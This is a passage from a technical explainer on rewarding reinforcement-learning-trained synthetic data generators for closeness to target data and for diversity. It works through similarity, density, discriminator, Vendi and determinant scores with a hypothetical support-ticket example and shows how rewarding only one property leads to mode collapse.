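# Rewarding synthetic data generators for closeness to target data and for diversity, and how they collapse when only one is rewarded

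## What a synthetic data generator is asked to do

Synthetic data is training data that a model writes in place of people. Usually one model, the generator, writes the examples and a second model learns from them. An example may be a customer's email, a maths problem with its answer, or a piece of faulty code to repair. A generator can work from a prompt alone, but developers can also train it by reinforcement learning. A program gives each output a numerical score, called the reward, and an update to the generator makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can measure how close an example is to real data from the task, how far it is from examples already written, or both. Rewarding only one tends to spoil the data.

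### Why people generate training examples

One reason to use synthetic data is cost. Lambert's textbook on the training that follows pretraining, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes synthetic data as much cheaper than human data and easier to revise. Synthetic data can also be produced in large quantities. Alpaca, an early synthetic dataset from 2023, held 52,000 prompts, while the later Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts 3 each hold over a million.

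Another reason to generate data is that suitable real data is scarce. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* that a model learns most from tasks it can solve some of the time. As models improve, any fixed collection of tasks becomes too easy, and people cannot write harder ones fast enough. In other settings, real data is plentiful but nobody is allowed to collect it. In *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) work with text that must stay on users' phones. They use a generator on a central server to write substitute text, then train the model that will run on the phones on that text.

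Training a generator with a reward can achieve more than prompting alone. Wolf and colleagues rewarded a generator for the estimated difficulty of its coding puzzles, aiming for puzzles that a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, would solve between one and three times in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the share of puzzles in that band from 10.1% to 20.0%. This result doesn't measure resemblance to target data, but it shows how much scoring individual examples can change a generator's output. Hou and colleagues rewarded closeness to real text and tested their method on abstracts from the biology preprint server bioRxiv. Their trained generator closed 68% of the accuracy gap between fully private and non-private training, compared with 52% for earlier synthetic-data methods, which refine the prompt without changing the generator's weights.

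### What the generator receives

Every generator gets a prompt, which often includes seed examples, existing texts that show the form wanted. In their maths experiments, Wolf and colleagues included two problems from existing collections in the prompt. In their software experiments, they gave the generator access to a working code repository and asked it to introduce a bug. For each prompt, Hou and colleagues drew three texts at random from a public or model-written collection and asked for a similar fourth. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, gave their generator Wikipedia articles to paraphrase.

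The designer usually also holds a sample of target data. The target distribution is the distribution of real task data that the synthetic data should resemble, and it is known only through such a sample. The generator need not see the sample. In Hou and colleagues' system, the real texts never leave the phones. The phones score the synthetic texts and send the server only the scores, with noise added for privacy, so the generator learns about the private texts only through the reward.

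A reward can also pull a generator away from what the prompt describes. Thrush and colleagues used a reward to make their generator paraphrase articles in a new language that no prompt mentioned. So a designer cannot rely on the prompt to supply a property that the reward ignores.

### The training loop

Many of the generators discussed here are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method to train a model on mathematics, and it applies to data generation without change.

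1. For each prompt, the generator writes a group of outputs. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. A reward function gives each output a number.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. An update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much any single update can change.
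5. A penalty holds the generator near its starting point, and the next round begins with the updated generator.

Written out, the advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If a group of four outputs earns rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The first output becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two contribute nothing to the update. Rewards of 0.701, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.699 give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation makes a trivial difference in score count as much as a large one. Lambert discusses this side effect, and some variants of GRPO avoid it by leaving out the division. It matters for reward design because a score that barely separates two equally good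 examples will still train the generator to prefer one of them.

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of outputs. If all outputs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from them. *Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that this happens when the whole group receives one shared score, for instance for how well it matches a stated distribution. To reward the make-up of a group, the designer first has to divide the credit among its members.

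There is also a practical reason to score examples separately. The most direct measure of a synthetic dataset is the performance of a model trained on it, but each training run produces only one score for the whole dataset. Thrush and colleagues estimate that rewarding a generator this way could take thousands of times as much compute as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They instead reward each text according to how much it contributed to the trained model's result. This reward still depends on the rest of the dataset, since the other texts are part of the same training run. From here on, "per-example reward" means a reward that depends only on the example being scored, not on what else the generator writes. Such rewards are simple and take little compute, but they also lead most readily to collapse.

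Some systems use the same components with a different algorithm. Hou and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one scored higher than the other.

### The KL penalty

The restraint in step 5 compares the generator with a reference model, which is the generator as it was before reinforcement learning. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. In training, the algorithm estimates it from the generator's own outputs, as the average of

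log(probability under the generator) − log(probability under the reference model).

A coefficient, beta, sets the penalty for each unit of drift. *DeepSeekMath* set beta to 0.04. Wolf and colleagues used 0.05 for code puzzles and 0.1 for maths.

The penalty is largest when the generator writes text that the reference model would almost never have written, which is why Lambert presents it as a guard against nonsensical outputs. It is much smaller when the generator only stops writing some of what it used to write. Suppose the reference model writes two kinds of text equally often, and the generator drops one kind but is otherwise unchanged. The divergence is then log 2, or about 0.69. If the objective is reward minus beta times the divergence, and beta is 0.04, dropping half of what the generator used to write lowers the objective by less than 0.03.

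In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the book, Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents have dropped the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi's K2 and K3.

### How a program compares two texts

Both closeness and distance need a measure of similarity that a program can compute thousands of times. The common choice is based on embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the meaning of a text. Developers train embedding models to produce nearby vectors for texts with similar meanings, so two complaints about a late parcel should have nearby vectors even if they share few words.

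Cosine similarity then compares two vectors by the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but the arithmetic is the same. Any reward based on cosine similarity depends on which examples the embedding model gives similar vectors.

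### Two demands

A useful synthetic dataset has to resemble the target data without repeating itself. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) treat these as separate properties. They define quality as the data's correctness or its alignment with a target distribution, and diversity as its coverage and lack of self-similarity. They find that quality mainly helps the trained model on inputs like those it trained on, while diversity mainly helps it on unfamiliar ones, and that improving one often reduces the other. Research on image generators has long made the same distinction. In *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, Borji (2021) distinguishes fidelity, which is how realistic an image is, from diversity, which is how well the images capture the variation in real data.

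A dataset can meet either demand and completely fail the other. Havrilla and colleagues require a high-quality dataset to lie entirely within the range of the target distribution. A thousand copies of one genuine example would meet that requirement but have no diversity, while a thousand unrelated texts scraped from anywhere would be diverse but useless. A dataset that meets both demands can still have the wrong proportions, with kinds of examples that are rare in the target distribution appearing as often as common ones.

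### Mode collapse, model collapse and repetition

A mode is a kind of example around which a distribution concentrates. Mode collapse occurs when a generator concentrates on one or a few of the target's modes and stops producing the others. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. Borji defines it in much the same way for those networks. Language model generators can also collapse. Wolf and colleagues found that theirs converged on a single topic when they trained it against one fixed scoring model.

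Model collapse is a different process from mode collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines it as the decline in a generative model's output when each version trains on data from earlier versions and not on fresh real data. It takes several generations of models, whereas mode collapse can happen in one run of reinforcement learning, with no model ever training on the synthetic data. *Context Collapse* reports at least eight definitions of model collapse, and *Position* (2025) checked 28 prominent papers by hand and found that many never define the term. Repeated retraining can also make a model lose modes. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, use "mode collapse" for a model that narrows over many rounds of retraining on outputs selected by a single reward. Here, "mode collapse" refers to the output of one generator and "model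 collapse" to a succession of models.

Collapse is different from repetition within one text, such as the same sentence written five times in a row, which anyone can see in a single output. A collapsed generator may write fluent, well-formed examples every time, so the fault shows only when someone compares many of them.

### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a company wants synthetic support tickets to train a model that sorts its incoming mail. Real tickets come in three kinds. Password problems (kind A) make up 0.6 of them, billing questions (kind B) 0.3, and requests to export data (kind C) 0.1. The generator can also write text that isn't a support ticket, such as a recipe (kind X). Kind X's share of the target is 0.

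The table gives the cosine similarity between a ticket of one kind and a ticket of another.

| | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A generator that matched the target would write about 600 A tickets, 300 B and 100 C in every thousand. One that wrote a thousand A tickets would have collapsed onto a single mode. Each ticket would look real, but the sorting model would get no examples of the kinds that make up 40% of the company's mail. Ten tickets drawn at random from the target contain no C about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a small batch with a kind missing doesn't prove that the generator has collapsed.

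The similarity of 1 within a kind is a simplification. Two real password complaints differ in wording and detail, so their embeddings would score somewhat below 1. With the table's numbers, 600 differently worded A tickets score the same as 600 copies of one A ticket, so the example can show a generator losing whole kinds of ticket but not losing variety within a kind.

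## Scoring closeness to the target data

A closeness score measures how near one generated example is to the target data. The target data is a sample of many texts, so the designer has to decide how to turn many comparisons into one number. That decision determines whether the score penalises rare kinds of example.

### Average similarity to the target sample

The simplest score is the average cosine similarity between a generated text x and the n texts in the target sample, t_1 to t_n:

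mean score(x) = (1/n) Σ cos(x, t_i).

Hou and colleagues ranked their synthetic texts this way. In *DP-RFT*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same average to train a language model on medical abstracts, news articles, chat logs and meeting transcripts. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO.

If the target sample holds the three kinds of support ticket in their true proportions, the scores are:

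- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.79
- B: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64
- C: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46
- X: 0.10

A data-export request (C) is as genuine as a password complaint (A), yet it scores 0.33 less because few target tickets resemble it.

When all embeddings have length 1, the mean score equals the product of x with the average of the target vectors. The score therefore depends only on the centre of the target data, not on how the data spreads around it. It also takes little compute, because each text needs only one comparison, however large the target sample. In Hou and colleagues' benchmark, scoring 18,000 synthetic texts took about 0.01 seconds of GPU time per simulated user in each round, while writing the texts and training the generator took more than 13,500 seconds on the server.

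A text can score higher than any real example if its embedding lies at the centre of the real ones. A ticket that blended all three requests, with an embedding in the direction of the average vector, would score 0.84. Real tickets average 0.71 against the sample, so a generator that averages more than 0.71 has moved towards the centre, not become more realistic. Xu and colleagues observed this with medical abstracts. Real abstracts had a mean similarity of 0.54 to one another, and a generator rewarded only for similarity reached 0.56, but its output was worse training data than the output of a generator that also had to follow its prompt.

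One remedy is to compute a separate centre for each kind of example. In *Reinforcement-Guided Synthetic Data Generation for Privacy-Sensitive Identity Recognition*, Jia, Du and colleagues (2026) generated images of people and scored each image against the average for the same person. For the tickets, this would compare a billing question with the average billing question, so B would no longer lose to A. The designer needs a label for every target example and a prompt that asks for a particular kind. Jia and colleagues warn that the score may still keep a generator within a small region around each centre.

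### Similarity to the nearest target example

A second option is to keep only the best match:

nearest score(x) = the largest of cos(x, t_1), …, cos(x, t_n).

This is one setting of NormSim, a measure that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* to select captioned web images for training. NormSim raises each similarity to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Averaging instead of summing keeps the ranking the same and makes scores for different values of p comparable. On the tickets, p = 1 gives the mean score. With p = 2, A, B and C score 0.83, 0.68 and 0.49, and with p = 10 they score 0.95, 0.89 and 0.79. As p grows without limit, the score depends only on the nearest example, and all three score 1. X scores 0.10 for every p.

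The nearest score removes the penalty on rare kinds of ticket, but it gives the generator no extra reward for writing them. Wang and colleagues say that NormSim accepts anything close to any target example and does not consider diversity. That was less of a problem for them because they were selecting from a fixed pool of images, whereas a generator can write the same ticket any number of times.

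The nearest score also rewards copying. An exact copy of a target text scores 1, the maximum, while a newly written password complaint might score 0.9 with a real embedding model. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the score in *Rethinking Data Synthesis* to analyse synthetic instructions, not as a training signal. They interpreted values near 1 as repetition of existing data and values near 0 as off-target text, and the data that helped most scored in the middle. A designer could reward a middle band of similarity, but would have to find the band by experiment.

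The comparison can also run in the other direction, scoring x by how many target texts have it as their nearest synthetic text. Suppose the sample holds 100 tickets and the generator writes eight A tickets, one B and one C. The eight A tickets share 60 matches, an average of 7.5 each, while the B ticket gets 30 and the C ticket 10. This count favours neglected kinds, but it is no longer a per-example reward because it depends on the rest of the batch. Hou and colleagues found that it worked much worse than average similarity. They suggest that it often gave every text written for a prompt a score of zero, making the choice between a better and a worse text essentially random.

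### Local density

A density score measures how crowded the target data is around x. A common form uses a Gaussian kernel:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−|x − t_i|² / 2σ²).

Jia and colleagues used this average as one part of a larger reward. The bandwidth σ sets how near a target text must be to count toward the score. With σ = 0.5, the tickets' scores are 0.65 for A, 0.39 for B, 0.18 for C and 0.03 for X. As σ shrinks, the scores approach the target proportions of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.

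However, a generator doesn't write each kind in proportion to its reward, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, which is still A. A very wide bandwidth ranks the tickets as the mean score does, while a very narrow one gives almost no reward to any text that isn't nearly a copy of a target text. The density score needs n comparisons per text, as the nearest score does, and the designer also has to choose the bandwidth, σ.

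### A trained discriminator

A discriminator is a model that learns to tell real examples from synthetic ones. Its estimate of the probability that an example is real can serve as the reward, so the designer doesn't need to choose a similarity formula. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (Espinosa-Dice, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLSyn, which uses this kind of reward to generate patient records. After each PPO update to the generator, the discriminator trains again on real records and fresh synthetic ones.

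The researchers tested RLSyn by training classifiers on its synthetic records and testing them on real patient data. They measured performance by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On a hospital dataset of 180,746 stays, RLSyn's records gave an AUC of 0.902, compared with 0.906 for a diffusion model and 0.764 for a generative adversarial network. On a diabetes dataset of 4,537 patient-days, the AUCs were 0.873, 0.871 and 0.747, in the same order. These results don't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the reward system also included a bonus for varied output and a penalty for averages that differed from those in the real data. The researchers say they cannot tell which component mattered most. Their generator was also a small network that fills in table rows, not a language model.

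What a discriminator favours depends on what the generator currently writes. If it trains on equal numbers of real and synthetic examples and learns perfectly, its score is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)),

where p(x) is the share of that kind in the target and g(x) its share in the generator's output. Suppose the generator writes 80% A, 10% B, 5% C and 5% X. Then A scores 0.43, B 0.75, C 0.67 and X 0, so the neglected kinds now earn more than the common one. If the generator responds by writing 80% B, 10% A and 10% C, a retrained discriminator lowers B to 0.27 and raises A to 0.86. A discriminator frozen after the first round would still give B 0.75. Frozen, it is a per-example reward. Retrained, it responds to everything the generator has been writing.

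| Score | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Nearest example | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Density, σ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Perfect discriminator, first round | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |

Discriminators are less reliable in practice than in the formula. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe two well-known failures in adversarial networks. A discriminator that is too strong stops giving useful feedback, and mode collapse can occur because one common output often passes as real. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) avoided discriminators for such reasons and compared whole distributions instead.

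In *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to generate texts with labelled claims, premises and the relations between them. For each real text, the generator wrote three synthetic ones, and a discriminator tried to pick out the real one. The generator earned a higher reward when the discriminator gave the real text a lower probability of being real. Freezing the discriminator made the data less useful. On student essays, the average F1 score (an accuracy measure, here out of 100) of a model trained with the data fell from 75.9 to 72.6.

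The published formula gives all three synthetic texts in a set the same discriminator reward, which cancels out if the three texts form one GRPO group. Scoring each text separately would avoid this problem.

Training a discriminator alongside the generator is slow. With the smallest training sets, Zhang and colleagues' method took 7.6 to 9.3 hours, compared with about one hour when they fine-tuned a generator without a reward.

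### Detecting copies

Zhang and colleagues found in early experiments that their generator sometimes made only shallow changes to the source text or reused its wording, so they added a penalty for word overlap above a threshold. Without the penalty, the F1 score on essays fell from 75.9 to 74.2. Such a penalty covers only the text in the prompt, but the reward can also lead a generator towards target texts it has never seen.

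The usual check is the distance to closest record (DCR), the distance from a synthetic example to the nearest real one. This distance means little by itself. An unusual example is naturally far from everything, and a routine one may be close to a real text by chance. Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data*, therefore compare it with held-out data, real examples that played no part in training:

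1. Split the real examples into two equal halves, and use only one half for training or for computing the reward.
2. For each synthetic example, find the nearest real example in each half.
3. Count the share of synthetic examples that lie nearer to the half in use, with ties counting as one half.

A generator that copies nothing should score about 50%, and a much higher score indicates copying. The two sets must be the same size, because a larger set is more likely to contain the nearest example. With 900 examples in use and 100 held out, a generator that copies nothing would score about 90%. Exact matches need the same comparison, because if customers often send identical one-line tickets, some synthetic tickets should match real ones too. Sidorenko and colleagues advise against simply deleting these matches.

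An average distance can hide a few copied records, so *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) also reports the share of synthetic records that are almost identical to a real one. *ReMIA* (2026) describes a measure that counts how many training records are closer to a synthetic record than to a held-out one.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the data protects privacy. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) generated more than 10,000 synthetic tables, most of which passed. They then ran membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, and for some records the attacks reached an AUC above 0.8. In one census dataset, only one person had the Netherlands as their native country. Generators trained with that person's record included the Netherlands in 92% of their datasets, and generators trained without it never did. The distance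 test didn't detect this because one field barely changes the distance between whole records. A synthetic ticket that repeated a real customer's account number in otherwise new text could pass for the same reason. A designer can use the test to check whether the generator is mostly copying, but not to show that the data is safe to publish.

### What depends on the embedding model and the sample

The mean, nearest and density scores all use distances from an embedding model. If a different model gave billing questions and export requests a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.4, the mean score of C would rise from 0.46 to 0.61, even though the tickets were the same. If a model gives polite and angry complaints the same vector, no score based on it can reward a realistic mix of the two.

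Embedding models also make systematic errors. Wang and colleagues found that a caption containing the word "image" tends to match any picture. They corrected for this by accounting for how well each caption and picture matched unrelated partners. Xu and colleagues warn that embedding models can give high similarity scores to dissimilar documents, especially long ones. To guard against this, they gave zero reward to any text that followed its prompt too loosely.

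A small target sample affects each score differently. Ten random tickets contain no export request about 35% of the time (see the first section). When that happens, the nearest score of C falls from 1 to 0.4, while its mean score falls only from 0.46 to 0.40. A perfect discriminator would give C zero, because the sample would contain no real example of C. The nearest score is also more sensitive than the mean score to errors in the sample. One stray recipe among 100 target tickets raises the nearest score of X from 0.10 to 1, but its mean score only to 0.11.

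A small sample can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues ran their method with 15 real essays. A model trained on those essays alone had an average F1 of 45.2, and adding the synthetic data raised it to 53.3. However, a sample this small leaves few essays to hold out for a copying test.

### Closeness and other per-example rewards

An example can be close to the target data and still be bad. A realistic password complaint labeled "billing" gets a perfect nearest score if only the text is compared, but it would train the sorting model on a wrong label. A well-written recipe might get full marks for quality and only 0.10 for closeness. Difficulty is also separate from closeness, since it depends on the model that has to solve the task. Unlike quality, correctness and difficulty scores, a closeness score requires a target sample.

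Some systems therefore score these properties separately. *RePro* (2025) trains a model to rewrite web text, with one reward for improving on the original's quality and others for keeping its meaning, structure and length. These other rewards measure closeness to one source text rather than to a target distribution. Zhang and colleagues added a correctness reward alongside their discriminator, based on whether a separate model agreed with the generated labels. Average F1 rose from 53.3 to 54.1 on essays and from 51.1 to 52.3 on medical abstracts, but fell from 48.8 to 48.2 on public comments. The gains on the first two datasets suggest that realistic examples did not always have correct labels.

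Other systems reward usefulness more directly. *Optimsyn* (2026) estimates how much each question and answer would help a target model learn, much as Thrush and colleagues do for individual texts. Neither reward requires an example to resemble real data.

A designer can still learn something about closeness rewards from experiments with quality, correctness or difficulty rewards, because a fixed score for any of these properties ignores repetition. The thousandth password complaint gets the same 0.79 as the first. The experiments are less useful for predicting what the generator will end up producing. A mean-similarity reward favours the centre of the target data, while a correctness reward favours whatever is easiest for the generator to get right, which may be a rare kind of example or one that the target doesn't contain at all.

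## Scoring distance from existing examples

A diversity score rewards an example for being far from a set of other examples. The designer has to choose this comparison set, decide what counts as a difference between two examples, and divide the credit for a varied set among its members.

### The comparison set

The simplest comparison set is the current batch, which is everything the generator writes for one update. Some systems compare only the outputs in one GRPO group, which share a prompt. *DRA-GRPO* (2025), a method for training models to solve maths problems, lowers a solution's reward the more it resembles the rest of its group. Groups and batches are small, so the comparisons take little compute. However, comparing within a group misses repetition across prompts, and even comparing across the whole batch misses repetition across updates. A generator could write the same ten varied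 tickets in every batch and still earn a high diversity score.

Comparing with the full history detects that repetition, but an average over a long history barely changes when a new example is added. Suppose the generator has written ten tickets (eight A, one B and one C), and distance is one minus cosine similarity. The next export request (C) has an average distance of 0.54 from those ten. Adding one more C to the history lowers this to 0.49. In a history of 10,000 tickets with the same proportions, one more C lowers it by only 0.00005. *DiveR-CT* (2024) shows that the effect of one more example always shrinks towards zero as the history grows, so the generator can keep repeating itself while barely lowering its score.

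The distance to the nearest earlier example doesn't fade in this way, but it can penalise repetition too much. Once the history contains one ticket of each kind, every further genuine ticket in the example scores zero, even though 60% of the target tickets are password complaints. With real embeddings, new wording would still score above zero, but the score would shrink as the history fills up.

Comparing each new text with only a small sample of earlier ones keeps the computation per text fixed. *VOYAGER* (Amballa, Saidutta et al., 2025) uses about ten "anchor" texts chosen to be unlike one another. Another option is to put earlier examples in the prompt. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu et al., 2026) trains one model both to write and to solve optimization problems, such as production planning. It stores earlier problems in a buffer, limits how many may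 share the same basic structure, and shows the generator a few each time. Without the buffer, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 81.6% to 72.9%. The solver also trained on problems from the buffer, which may explain part of the drop.

The comparison set can also be the seed data, as in Zhang and colleagues' penalty for reusing the source text's wording, described in the previous section. This discourages copying from the prompt but doesn't stop the generator from repeating its own outputs. Rewarding distance from the seed data can also conflict with a closeness score. If the seed data is the target sample, an example's distance from its nearest seed is one minus its closeness score for that seed, so adding the two with equal weights gives every example the same reward.

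### What counts as a difference

The measures that take the least compute count shared words. BLEU, devised to grade machine translation, scores how many short word sequences two texts share. Such measures detect copied wording but miss paraphrases, and a generator can improve its score by adding words. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, trained a generator of maths questions with a reward that included a BLEU-based penalty. The average question grew from 45.6 to 168.9 words over the rounds of training, and the variety of adjacent word pairs recovered only after the questions had become much longer.

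Embeddings are better at recognising paraphrases but have the weaknesses described in the previous section. A designer can also sort examples into clusters and treat two examples as different only if they are in different clusters. The clusters can come from word overlap, embeddings or a trained classifier, as in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). To limit similar problems, Jiang and colleagues instead use explicit categories: the problem type, the number of variables, the number of constraints, and whether the goal is to minimise or maximise.

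An example's value for training often depends on the skill it exercises. Two maths problems can have different stories and embeddings but require the same calculation. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares questions by the code that would solve them.

### Turning a set's diversity into one example's reward

The table shows how the next ticket scores against the same ten earlier tickets (eight A, one B and one C). Higher scores mean a higher reward.

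| Score for the next ticket | A | B | C | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Distance to the nearest ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One minus the cluster's share | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Average distance favours rare kinds, but it also favours kinds that are unlike the rest. C scores higher than B only because C is less similar to A. The cluster score treats each kind as a cluster and counts the new ticket as a member. It depends only on how common a kind is, so B and C score the same. A recipe (X) scores highest on every row because none of these scores measures whether an example belongs to the task.

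Marginal contribution measures how much an example adds to the diversity of the set:

contribution(x) = diversity of the set with x − diversity of the set without x.

*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a model that rewrites worked solutions. It defines a set's diversity as the average distance between its members and compares only correct rewrites of the same problem. A rewrite that lowers the average scores zero. The ten tickets in the example are 0.21 apart on average. Adding another A lowers that average, so it scores zero, while adding a C raises it by 0.06.

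With this definition of diversity, marginal contribution differs less from average distance than it seems to. For a set of m examples including x, the formula simplifies to

contribution(x) = (2/m) × (average distance from x to the others − average distance among the others).

Within a group, marginal contribution equals average distance times a positive constant, plus another constant. GRPO's normalisation removes both constants, so if diversity were the only reward, the two scores would train the generator identically, except that the floor sets all negative contributions to zero. The two scores differ substantially if the designer measures the set's diversity another way.

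### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduces a measure that estimates how many distinct examples a set effectively contains. The calculation has three steps:

1. Fill an n × n matrix with the similarity of every pair of examples, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide it by n.
2. Find the matrix's eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_n. These numbers add up to 1 and describe how evenly the set spreads over independent directions.
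3. Compute exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i), counting 0 log 0 as zero.

The Vendi score runs from 1, when all examples are identical, to n, when no two are at all similar. For two examples with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two A tickets have eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1. An A ticket and a B ticket have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of 1.75. An A ticket and a recipe have a score of 1.99.

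The Vendi score depends on the proportions of the three kinds. The batch of eight A, one B and one C scores 1.70, and a batch with the target's proportions (six, three and one) scores 2.10. A batch with equal numbers of each kind scores 2.51, so a generator that maximised the score would write more export requests and fewer password complaints than the target has.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores, with a setting called the order that determines how much weight rare items get. The paper recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are more sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. At infinite order, the score is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the batch with eight A tickets scores 1.18 and the batch with the target's proportions scores 1.37.

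A Vendi score depends on the similarity function used to compute it. Jiang and colleagues based similarity on single words and adjacent word pairs. A sample of 300 of their generated problems scored 244, compared with 178 for 300 problems from an existing synthetic dataset. The average similarity of a problem to its nearest neighbour was also lower, at 0.32 compared with 0.56. Their problems were therefore more varied in wording, but problems with different wording can still require the same mathematics.

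### The determinant, or volume

The determinant of the similarity matrix, this time not divided by n, also measures diversity. If each example is an arrow of length 1, the determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span. The volume is large when the arrows point in very different directions and zero when two of them are identical. For two examples with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². An A ticket and a B ticket therefore score 0.75, an A ticket and a recipe score 0.99, and two A tickets score 0. A set with one ticket of each genuine kind scores 0.59.

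*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses the determinant as a reward because average distance can miss tight clusters. A set of two identical password complaints and two identical recipes has an average distance of 0.60, slightly higher than the 0.57 for a set of tickets A, B and C, although it contains only two different texts. Its determinant is 0, compared with 0.59 for the three tickets.

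The determinant can also be too strict, because a single exact duplicate reduces it to zero, however varied the other examples are. Amballa and colleagues approximate the Vendi score of n examples as n times the n-th root of the determinant, when the similarity matrix has 1s on its diagonal. The approximation is close for one A, one B and one C, giving 2.52 when the true score is 2.51. It fails for the batch with eight A tickets, giving 0 when the true score is 1.70. A reward based directly on the determinant would be the same for that batch as for ten copies of one ticket.

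To credit one example, a designer can divide the determinant of the whole set by the determinant without that example. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) does this to reward agents for taking different courses of action. For one A, one B and one C, removing C leaves a determinant of 0.75, so C's credit is 0.59/0.75, or 0.79. A and B get 0.70 each. Duplicates would make this calculation 0/0, so the method adds 0.0001 to each diagonal entry. If the determinant is still no more than 10⁻¹⁰, the method uses average dissimilarity instead. Four identical outputs in a group trigger this switch, so the determinant's advantage over average distance disappears when a group has badly collapsed.

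VOYAGER uses the determinant to select examples rather than to train a generator. Amballa and colleagues' procedure repeats these steps:

1. A language model writes ten texts from a prompt.
2. The program calculates how much each text would increase the volume of the anchor set. It keeps texts whose gain exceeds a threshold and adds them to the anchors.
3. If it rejects any texts, a language model criticises the prompt and writes new versions intended to reach different material.
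4. The program cuts the anchors back to ten by random sampling that favours sets with a large volume.

The researchers used GPT-4o mini to write 500 school maths questions. Simple prompting gave a Vendi score of 3.0, and asking the model to avoid recent examples gave 3.1. Asking it to list topics first gave 8.7, and VOYAGER gave 18.8. A panel of language models rated VOYAGER's questions slightly lower in quality than the simply prompted ones, at 14.8 out of 15 compared with 15.0.

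The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 7B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions with answers written by GPT-4. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school maths, was 45.7% with VOYAGER's questions and 35.7% with questions from simple prompting. With only 500 VOYAGER questions, it was 42.8%. VOYAGER took 793 calls to a language model to generate the 1,000 questions, compared with 100 for simple prompting. The results show that more varied questions can train a better model, but they don't show that reinforcement learning on the same measure would produce such questions. VOYAGER can discard a bad text without changing the generator, whereas a reward changes what the generator writes next.

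### R-Diverse: changing both the set and the measure

Li and colleagues tested the comparison set and the distance measure in a system where a poor choice of either could harm training. They started from R-Zero, a 2025 system that trains two copies of a language model in turn. One copy, the generator, writes maths questions, and the other, the solver, learns to answer them. The generator's reward combines difficulty with a penalty for repetition. R-Zero has no target sample, so the reward includes no closeness score.

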